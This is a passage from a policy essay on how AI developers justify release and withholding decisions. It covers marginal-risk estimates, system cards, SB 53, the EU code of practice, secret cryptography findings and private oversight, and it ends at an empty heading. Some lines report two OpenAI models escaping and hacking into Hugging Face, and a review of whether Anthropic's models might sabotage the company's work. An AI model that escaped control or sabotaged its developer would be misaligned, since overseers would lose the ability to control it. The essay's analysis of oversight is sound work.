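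The developer then asks how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. The makers of email filters could use the published model to generate fake invoices and train their filters on them, so that the filters stop 93 per cent of fake invoices. That would reduce the loss to $27.3 million and the added risk to $7.3 million.

Finally, the developer states its uncertainties and assumptions. The least certain number is the share of fake invoices that companies would pay. If it stayed at 2 per cent, the release would reduce fraud by $1.8 million, because the better filters would outweigh the extra invoices, but at 5 per cent the release would increase fraud by $25.5 million. The release makes fraud worse if companies pay more than about 2.2 per cent of the fake invoices, so a critic knows which number to challenge. The developer could also measure this share by sending harmless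 fakes to companies that had agreed to take part in a trial.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. On their own, those six studies could not show that open weights had added to the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to two real threats. People have long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent, but open image models adapted to a particular victim let non-experts do it, sometimes on a phone. The researchers judged this marginal risk considerable and hard to defend against. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. That was reasonable in February 2024, but two years later Mythos Preview was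 finding thousands of serious flaws. A marginal-risk estimate therefore needs a date, and a developer cannot reuse an old one for a new model.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Publishing a model gives it to both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines which side gains more. How much attackers gain depends on whether they could have got the same knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They gain most if they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but could not have produced it. Gangs that commit invoice fraud are in this zone if they can run a model but could not afford to train one.

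Defenders also need an effective remedy that they can distribute cheaply. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI often resembles the problem with the locks, because it exploits social habits that nobody can update centrally. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The backlog of unfixed flaws from Mythos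 Preview showed that even software can be harder to defend than their comparison suggests.

Their questions expose a weakness in the invoice calculation. Better filters may not require publication, since large email companies could probably build a similar model themselves, or the developer could send them the weights privately. If only the filter makers had the model, fraud would fall to $14 million. The filters' improvement also might not last, since attackers can train a model to evade a detector.

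The two papers differ over what to compare a release with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including existing technology and closed models. Shevlane and Dafoe would not let researchers justify publishing something by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Suppose three developers are about to publish equally good invoice-writing models. Each can truthfully claim that its release adds almost nothing, given the other two. If all three publish for this reason, the gangs get the model and no developer has counted the $7.3 million.

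Shevlane and Dafoe think each developer should ask what decision it wants the whole field to make. This is the better question while developers are still deciding whether to release, but it matters less once the weights of an equivalent model are public, because withholding another model cannot undo that release. A developer could avoid much of the dispute over what to compare its release with by publishing two estimates, one that compares it with models already available and one that assumes nobody else releases such a model.

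### Applying the same questions to withholding

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot settle a release decision by itself, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or count the cost of not releasing. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out benefits unrelated to security. A developer that withholds a model should therefore explain what lawful users lose, as well as which threat it is preventing and what attackers can already do. (The rate of false alarms that critics wanted for Mythos Preview belongs here, as evidence of what attackers would have gained.)

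Suppose the published invoice model would save 5,000 small companies $3,000 a year each, or $15 million in total. A third of the savings would go to accountants and clinics that are not allowed to send clients' records to an outside server, so they could run downloaded weights in their own offices but could not use a hosted service. The developer of a hosted service could block only some of the gangs. The last three rows assume that filter makers get the model and stop 93 per cent of invoices.

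| Decision | Fake invoices sent | Share paid after delivery | Fraud | Savings for users | Net gain over full withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold from everyone | 1.0 million | 2% | $20.0m | $0 | $0 |
| Give to filter makers only | 1.0 million | 2% | $14.0m | $0 | $6.0m |
| Offer as a hosted service | 1.2 million | 2.5% | $21.0m | $10.0m | $9.0m |
| Publish the weights | 1.3 million | 3% | $27.3m | $15.0m | $7.7m |

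On these numbers, hosting the model is the best choice and withholding it from everyone is the worst. But publishing would be better than hosting if companies paid fewer than about 2.9 per cent of the fakes instead of 3 per cent, with everything else unchanged. No developer could estimate the share that precisely before a release. An honest developer would admit that the two options are too close to rank and give some other reason for choosing between them.

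One such reason is that a developer can shut down a hosted service if fraud turns out worse than expected. A developer that gives this reason would need to state what result would persuade it to publish, because otherwise a temporary restriction could last indefinitely. The accountants and clinics could still object that the burden of this caution falls on them. The companies that fall for the fake invoices could object to the whole table, since other people's savings do not compensate them for their losses.

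### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Developers publish their explanations in several kinds of document, whose names and contents overlap. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a particular model and describes how it performed in tests. A risk report assesses the overall danger from a developer's models at a given date, taking safeguards into account. Anthropic's scaling policy has provided for regular risk reports since version 3.0. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, an idea borrowed from industries such as nuclear power.

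| Document | What the developer claims | Evidence it usually offers | What outsiders still cannot verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The model behaved in certain ways in certain tests | Scores, examples, descriptions of safeguards | Whether testers tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities, and which results the developer left out |
| Risk report | The developer's models together pose a stated level of risk | Test results, incidents, reasoning about threats | How staff use unreleased models, and how well internal controls work |
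| Safety case | This system is safe enough for this use | Smaller claims that add up to the main one, each with its own support | Whether the underlying data are accurate, and whether the argument overlooks a way to fail |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is typical in its layout. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reports on behaviour connected with malicious use and loss of control, and then on abilities that could help with weapons, hacking or harmful manipulation. It describes a method and gives results for each.

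Developers' test results are hard for outsiders to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies test their main models extensively but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company it examined adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

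A developer also has to explain why a given score is good enough. Under the safety policy that xAI published in August 2025, a model was acceptable if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called such thresholds nearly meaningless. Arithmetic supports the complaint about restricted requests. A model that answers 4 per cent of them meets the standard, but someone who tries 20 wordings of a request would get at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent, if the attempts were independent.

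In a safety case, xAI would have had to argue from the 4 per cent figure that the model was safe to release, and a reader could have pointed out that attackers try more than once. A reader can find a gap like this without access to the model, but checking whether the figure is accurate requires access or an outside reviewer who has it.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the act covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time they deploy a new model, they must publish basic facts such as its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact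 the developer.

Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. If they redact part of a document, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years.

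The act uses "catastrophic" only for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, crimes that a model commits without human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The invoice fraud would not count. The act also does not require a developer to explain why a model's benefits justify releasing it.

The act does include a form of marginal risk. It excludes dangers from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that information was already available. This is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's position.

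SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how it manages that risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban covers exaggerating risks as well as playing them down, so a company that knowingly invented a catastrophic danger for publicity could break the law too. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, and $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest of them.

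A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The compulsory reports limit this silence for models a company deploys, but not for models it withholds. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but the public records law exempts these summaries. A company can therefore withhold a model without telling the public why.

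### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones. A code of practice, completed in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter normally send the EU's AI Office a report before they put a model on the market. They have to explain why they consider the risks acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how they made the decision. Such a report comes closer to a full account of a release decision than anything SB 53 requires.

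The public sees much less of it. Signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and only in as much detail as that requires. They can leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Officials in Brussels may therefore be able to check an explanation that outside researchers cannot read. Under the act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

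### Gaps, amendments and federal proposals

SB 53's separate rules on reporting incidents had an early test when two OpenAI models escaped and hacked into Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to require a report. This is understandable, because under the act a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. But outsiders need early evidence of this kind, including escapes that hurt nobody, to judge a developer's assurances.

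People who favour transparency disagree about how much it can achieve. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory disclosure is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had already written in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but holds that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and to ensure it learns of serious incidents. How much detail a developer's framework must contain is still an open question.

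New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a copy of California's disclosure rules saved in May 2026, shows no amendments. On December 7, California legislators introduced AB 1, which is still only a proposal. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the bill as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been".

Congress has not set a federal standard, but members have drafted bills that would override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June that a safety group criticised as too weak. A stronger Senate draft in September would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections,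 though the elections could also lead to a federal standard (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

### The missing reports of 2025

Before these laws applied, outsiders could demand documents only by holding companies to their promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and soon offered it to all its free users without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent breach of promises to the US government and at international summits. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the release was "experimental" and a card would follow when the model went into production.

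Google published a six-page card within about a month, while the model was still not final. That was sooner than Doshi had indicated, so the criticism probably sped it up. Fortune reported that one governance expert found the card's safety information "meager". Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". On April 28 Google added a mention of independent outside testers, which nobody could check. *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, notes that Google did not name the testers then or in further reports up to June.

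A longer report appeared in late June. In August, according to Fortune (2025), British lawmakers asked Google to define clearly when it considers a model deployed. The same question could come up under SB 53, whose definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google had said it used experimental releases to collect feedback and improve the model. A company might argue in court that the exclusion covers such releases, though this would be difficult to sustain for a model with hundreds of millions of potential users.

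Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI published much more for o3 and o4-mini. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 31.5 pages in their joint card, 16 of them on the most serious risks. A longer card is not necessarily better, but six pages leave little room to describe methods in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat them.

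xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Researchers at rival companies objected publicly, and Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quoted Samuel Marks of Anthropic calling the release "reckless". Marks worked for a competitor, but anyone could confirm that the document did not exist.

xAI published its safety policy the following month and soon broke it by releasing a coding model, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The accusation was possible only because xAI had put its policy in writing. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can now be fined.

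By late 2026, system cards had become common. Free Systems' *Model Cards* indexes 28 of them from nine developers, including xAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek. The card for GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long. Criticism, new laws and customers' expectations all encouraged developers to publish system cards, so nobody can say how much the disputes of 2025 contributed.

### What the Transparency Index measures

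The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 kinds of information, from training data to the effects of a model's use. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

The drop in the average score exaggerates how much less companies disclosed. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. They also added four companies that scored low, and without them the 2025 average would be about 49. But some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, though the stricter indicators may explain part of this.

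The index also offers some evidence on whether companies disclose more when asked. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and those that did made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, and that Anthropic was among those that stopped. Five of the largest developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

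Many of the indicators concern matters such as energy use and data workers, so a high score is not evidence that a company's models are safe or its release decisions sound. A company can also publish its models' weights and still score low, as DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) did.

Companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But companies that were already more open may have been more likely to sign. The 2025 scores came too early to show the effect of SB 53. Later scores could show it if large developers' improvement on risk assessments, which the act covers, is compared with their improvement on energy use, which it does not cover.

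## Checking reasons that cannot safely be published

When a developer leaves evidence out of a public report, readers cannot tell from the report alone whether it is covering up a weak argument or keeping an attack method away from people who would use it. Suppose a company withholds a model because it can find weaknesses in encryption. The most convincing proof would be a description of one of those weaknesses, which is also what an attacker most wants. The company may be telling the truth when it says it cannot publish its evidence, but a company that had exaggerated the danger or wanted to hide a method from its competitors could say the same thing.

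In late 2026 Anthropic published one set of findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and withheld another. A panel of outside specialists assessed the published set. OpenAI also withheld weaknesses it had found in cryptography.

### The results that anyone could check

A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break much of today's encryption. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore adopted "post-quantum" replacements. Several rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a new quantum attack on some of these problems, as Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

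On November 16, Anthropic sent its results to several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). It also showed the results to the US government before publishing, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). CIRG lists 21 members, nearly all from universities and research institutes, who serve in a personal capacity. The group launched amid online rumours that AI had broken encryption, but no public evidence confirmed a practical break, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic published on November 30, and CIRG released its assessment the same day.

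CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack matters in theory but does not threaten the new standards in practice. The lattices consist of *k* components, each of size *n*. Ignoring smaller factors, the attack's running time grows like *n* raised to the power poly(*k*) × log *n*, where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. If designers tried to strengthen a system by increasing *n*, its security against quantum computers would rise much more slowly than they had believed. But the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by increasing *k*.

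The formula also leaves out how large the attack is to begin with. The panel estimated that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical. The panel expected somebody to improve the new attack soon, and advised organisations to keep moving to the post-quantum standards at the highest security level they could manage.

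Because the mathematics is public, someone who distrusts Anthropic can check it without relying on the company's motives. Anthropic picked the first readers, but two weeks later anybody could look for mistakes they had missed. People still disagreed after publication about how much the result mattered. Matishak and Martin describe a backlash from security experts who pointed out that useful quantum computers were still years away. Both sides could argue from the same papers.

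Outsiders still had to take Anthropic's word that it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. That is reassuring only if the company searched hard, and an unsuccessful search leaves little to publish. CIRG therefore asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had withstood the attempts, and how much effort they had spent on each.

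### The findings that stayed secret

The other findings had been discussed privately since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They spoke to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

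On November 28, the mathematician Cook (2026) offered a reason in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* to suspect that the laboratories were not withholding encryption breakthroughs. Four days later, three US agencies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Few outsiders could have guessed from the companies' silence that such discoveries existed. In consultation with the companies, the agencies concluded that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

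The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid", and that it concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's lattice papers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and that Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The centre had no model to sell, so its statement is some evidence that the discovery is real. But it is unclear whether British mathematicians checked the result themselves. If they relied on the NSA, the statement was not independent confirmation.

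On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

| What outsiders wanted to know | Lattice results | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Systems concerned | Certain structured lattices, including those behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some cryptography in current use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
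| Method | Published in full | Secret |
| Date of discovery | By November 16, when reviewers received the results | "In recent months" |
| Severity | A cost estimate that others can recalculate | No immediate threat, with no figures |
| Who could check | Anyone with the training | US agencies, and perhaps British ones |

Rumours spread about the details missing from the right-hand column. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) noted that nobody had explained whether the findings weakened some mathematical assumptions or cracked them completely, and that people online feared banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

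Specialists made better guesses, several of which Soghoian (2026) collected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred that the secret might be an attack, using ordinary computers, on the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect much of the web. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than the public does. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

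A foreign intelligence service can follow Valsorda's reasoning too. The secrecy may therefore have done less to stop attackers from learning where to look than to stop ordinary organisations from learning how urgently to act. Soghoian feared that these organisations would rush their upgrades and cause outages. Still, the method itself stayed secret, and attackers need much more than the location of a weakness to exploit it.

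The companies that said "we cannot tell you" do seem to have found something real, since government agencies in two countries risked their credibility by backing the claim. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Doing so takes work, and outsiders can check part of it, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which kinds of encryption its server accepts. The severity of the weaknesses is much less certain, because everyone who has described them publicly in an official role has reasons to prevent a panic, and the two companies also benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

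In cryptography, a company can sometimes prove that it can break an algorithm without revealing how. An outside body could create an encryption key and keep the secret half, and the company could show that it can recover that half. Checking the answer takes seconds. However, attackers would learn from the demonstration which algorithm was weak, and if a full attack is still too expensive, the company could only break a scaled-down version. A company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its secret paper, a short code computed from the text. Readers could not reconstruct the paper from the code, but once the company released the paper, they could confirm that nobody had altered it. This would prove that the company had written the paper by the time it published the fingerprint, but not that the mathematics was right.

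### Careful disclosure without slower research

Besides wanting the findings kept quiet, the administration asked the laboratories to pause this research, according to VandeHei, who reports that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. Soghoian relays a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the research down and had proposed rules for any that continued. Under those rules, researchers would need security clearances, and the NSA would get a "first look" at what they found.

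Two days before that report, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, had argued against slowing down discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She still considers caution about publishing a discovery essential when it threatens systems in use and people need time to work out the implications and repair the damage. She also welcomes closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and researchers.

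She reasons that nobody can prove most encryption is unbreakable, so trust in it depends on skilled people having tried for decades to break it and failed. If the well-meaning ones stop trying, the systems stay just as weak, and their owners know less about them. She adds that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a handful of laboratories.

The timing of the discoveries supports that last point. If Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within a few months of each other, a third group could probably do so too. But this does not settle the officials' fear of theft. A country whose own models are too weak to make the discovery could still steal it once somebody else has made it. Whether a pause helps therefore depends on whether an independent discovery abroad or a successful theft is more likely in the next year or two. Anthropic and OpenAI said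 they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, which would reduce the chance of theft without stopping the research.

Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as *Fortune* disclosed beside her essay. The two companies cited the essay in their joint statement, and doing so served their interest in carrying on. But her reasoning does not support everything they might want, because she credits the strength of modern cryptography to open inquiry and independent peer review, and a finding kept secret permanently gets neither.

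### The influenza papers of 2011

Biologists had already tried publishing a result while leaving out the dangerous part. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 seldom passed from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

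The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. The board's members read the complete manuscripts in confidence. In December 2011 they recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board's advice was not binding, but the journals took it seriously and delayed publication.

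Leaving out the details was acceptable only if health officials and legitimate researchers could still get them, and nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. Laws on export controls and freedom of information made it hard to build one. In February 2012 a group convened by the World Health Organization, largely influenza specialists, concluded that publishing in full after a delay would serve public health better than publishing in part.

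At the end of March the board reversed its position after reading revised manuscripts and hearing new evidence, some of it classified. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets did not die when they caught the altered virus through the air, a point many people had misunderstood. The board also gave more weight to the chance that knowing the mutations would help officials watch for dangerous strains. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

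The confidential review worked as it should in one respect, because it let the authors correct a misunderstanding before the decision was final. The reversal can still look as if the board lost its nerve, and one member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. Outsiders could not read the evidence during those months, but they learned what the board recommended, why it changed its mind, and that a third of the voting members still objected to one paper. Readers of the joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI cannot tell whether the people who saw the secret findings disagreed about them.

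### Deadlines for software flaws

Computer security has a more settled procedure, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, who gets a set period to fix it before the researcher makes it public. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, allows 90. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details anyway.

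The deadline exists because makers used to delay acting on reports. By Project Zero's count, the average time to a repair fell from about 80 days to 52 in the three years up to 2021, and in 2021 makers missed only one deadline. These are Google's own figures, and makers may have become faster for other reasons too, but the figures suggest that companies can work to a deadline when they know someone will enforce it.

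In 2025 Project Zero began to announce, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the disclosure deadline would expire, without giving technical details. Outsiders could not check the flaw yet, but they knew when they would be able to. Anthropic and OpenAI told the public less in December 2026, naming no system and giving no date.

OpenAI borrowed the language of this procedure in 2019, when it described withholding GPT-2 as an experiment in responsible disclosure. The EFF objected that security researchers always intend to publish within a reasonable time, whereas OpenAI had announced no date or plan for a final release. The EFF also denied that any period of secrecy would reduce the danger, arguing that the risk would only grow as powerful institutions reproduced the work while the public remained ignorant. OpenAI had listed possible harms instead of providing a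 rigorous risk assessment, so independent researchers had little to examine.

OpenAI published the whole model after nine months, which partly answered the complaint about dates. A delay can help if people use the time, so the claim that no delay could help was too strong. Researchers spent those months studying how to detect machine-written text, although their detectors were still not accurate enough to rely on.

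The comparison with software flaws fits cryptography better, because software makers can replace a weak algorithm with a sound one. But replacement takes years. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and a US executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. Publishing the method after 90 days would expose everyone who had not yet switched. Switching also can't protect messages that spies have already recorded, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later.

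Even a long delay can end at a point that outsiders can recognise. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. The companies could commit to publishing once that share passed a stated level in the countries most exposed, and anyone could follow those countries' progress towards it.

The EFF's objection is stronger when a developer withholds a model rather than a finding. A flaw is no longer dangerous once everyone has repaired it, but a model that finds flaws can keep finding new ones, so the repairs are never complete. A developer that says it is giving defenders time must therefore explain what defenders will have achieved when the delay ends. Anthropic set a vague end to its delay by promising to release Mythos-class models once its safeguards were strong enough.

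### Who checks developers in private

When the evidence has to stay secret, the public can still ask who has seen it and whether those people are free to say what they think. AI developers are subject to four quite different kinds of private checking.

| Who checks | Who chooses them | What they see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | The government, though the developer often decides whether to let them in | Models before release, and sometimes classified intelligence | Whatever their agency permits, from full test scores to nothing |
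| METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | The report with few or no redactions, and answers to questions | Its own review, including disagreements |
| Evaluators placed inside a company | The company, unless a law says otherwise | Potentially training, internal use and staff discussions | Whatever their contract or the law allows |
| Employees who report concerns | Nobody | Whatever their job shows them | Usually nothing in public, but they can go to officials |

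One advantage of government testers is that the developer does not pick them. Britain's AI Security Institute published its scores for Mythos Preview along with the limits of its tests. The NSA's work on AI models is much harder to judge. VandeHei writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" without explaining why it keeps this quiet. He thinks this looks like smart, proactive government, and that no other federal agency has the skill to do it.

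It also means a developer may be unable to give its real reason for a delay, and may look evasive when it is only obeying the NSA. The company is accountable in Bovens' terms, but outsiders cannot tell whether the agency judged well.

Another problem with having the NSA review cryptographic findings is that a weakness that endangers Americans may also help the agency read foreign messages. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. He wants NIST to speak for the government, and he wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to discuss the briefings. As he understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have had to promise secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke. They can correct the government in private but cannot tell the public if the government ignores them.

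In 2025 METR, a California non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed whether its models might sabotage the company's own work. METR published its opinion. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy provided for more reviews like this, but required them only in some circumstances. Outside experts would see a risk report with few or no redactions and comment on it publicly. In a heading, Mowshowitz summarized a review from the autumn of 2026 as METR questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

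That is more informative than a simple approval. Readers learn that a knowledgeable critic agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its argument inadequate, so they know what to question next time. The weakness is that Anthropic chooses METR and supplies the evidence. METR can find a gap in an argument, but it may not notice a test result that the company never mentioned. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used computing credits they provided. It also needs their continued cooperation, which gives it some reason to be tactful.

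An evaluator who worked inside the company could look for what a report left out. Mowshowitz was still writing of a "quest" for such evaluators in October, and Amodei and Senator Kelly both called for them in November. Other industries already have on-site inspectors but differ on whether to publish their findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants and publishes most of their reports. Bank examiners also work inside large American banks, but the law keeps their findings confidential, partly because a bad report could start a run. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors knew nothing of the serious weaknesses that examiners had recorded well before the bank failed in 2023.

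An AI company that invites evaluators in can choose agreeable ones, keep them out of certain meetings and end the arrangement when it likes. If a regulator appointed and paid the evaluators, the company could not do these things. But evaluators who spend years beside the same engineers may come to share the engineers' views, whoever pays them. Rotating evaluators would help, but it would also remove people who know the company's systems well enough to notice when something is missing.

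Employees already know the systems, and the company cannot limit what they know to a prepared report. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report. The protection from punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a concealed test result would have to rely on other laws.

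SB 53 does not protect employees who take their concerns to journalists, as the people who spoke to Axios in November did. One reason for the limit is that someone who gives a reporter the details of an encryption flaw could cause the harm that secrecy was meant to prevent. An employee can instead tell an official that the company's stated reason is false, and the official can ask for the evidence without publishing it. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of such reports, with names removed and cases combined, so the public may learn how many employees complained but not which release they complained about.

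## Rules for those who ask developers to justify a release decision

Researchers and lawyers have proposed rules for releasing AI research since 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Most cover what developers should weigh and whom they should consult, but hardly any cover how journalists, rivals or campaigners should question the resulting decision. A badly chosen question can let a developer avoid serious scrutiny or push it into a worse decision.

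### Two warnings about safety as a pretext

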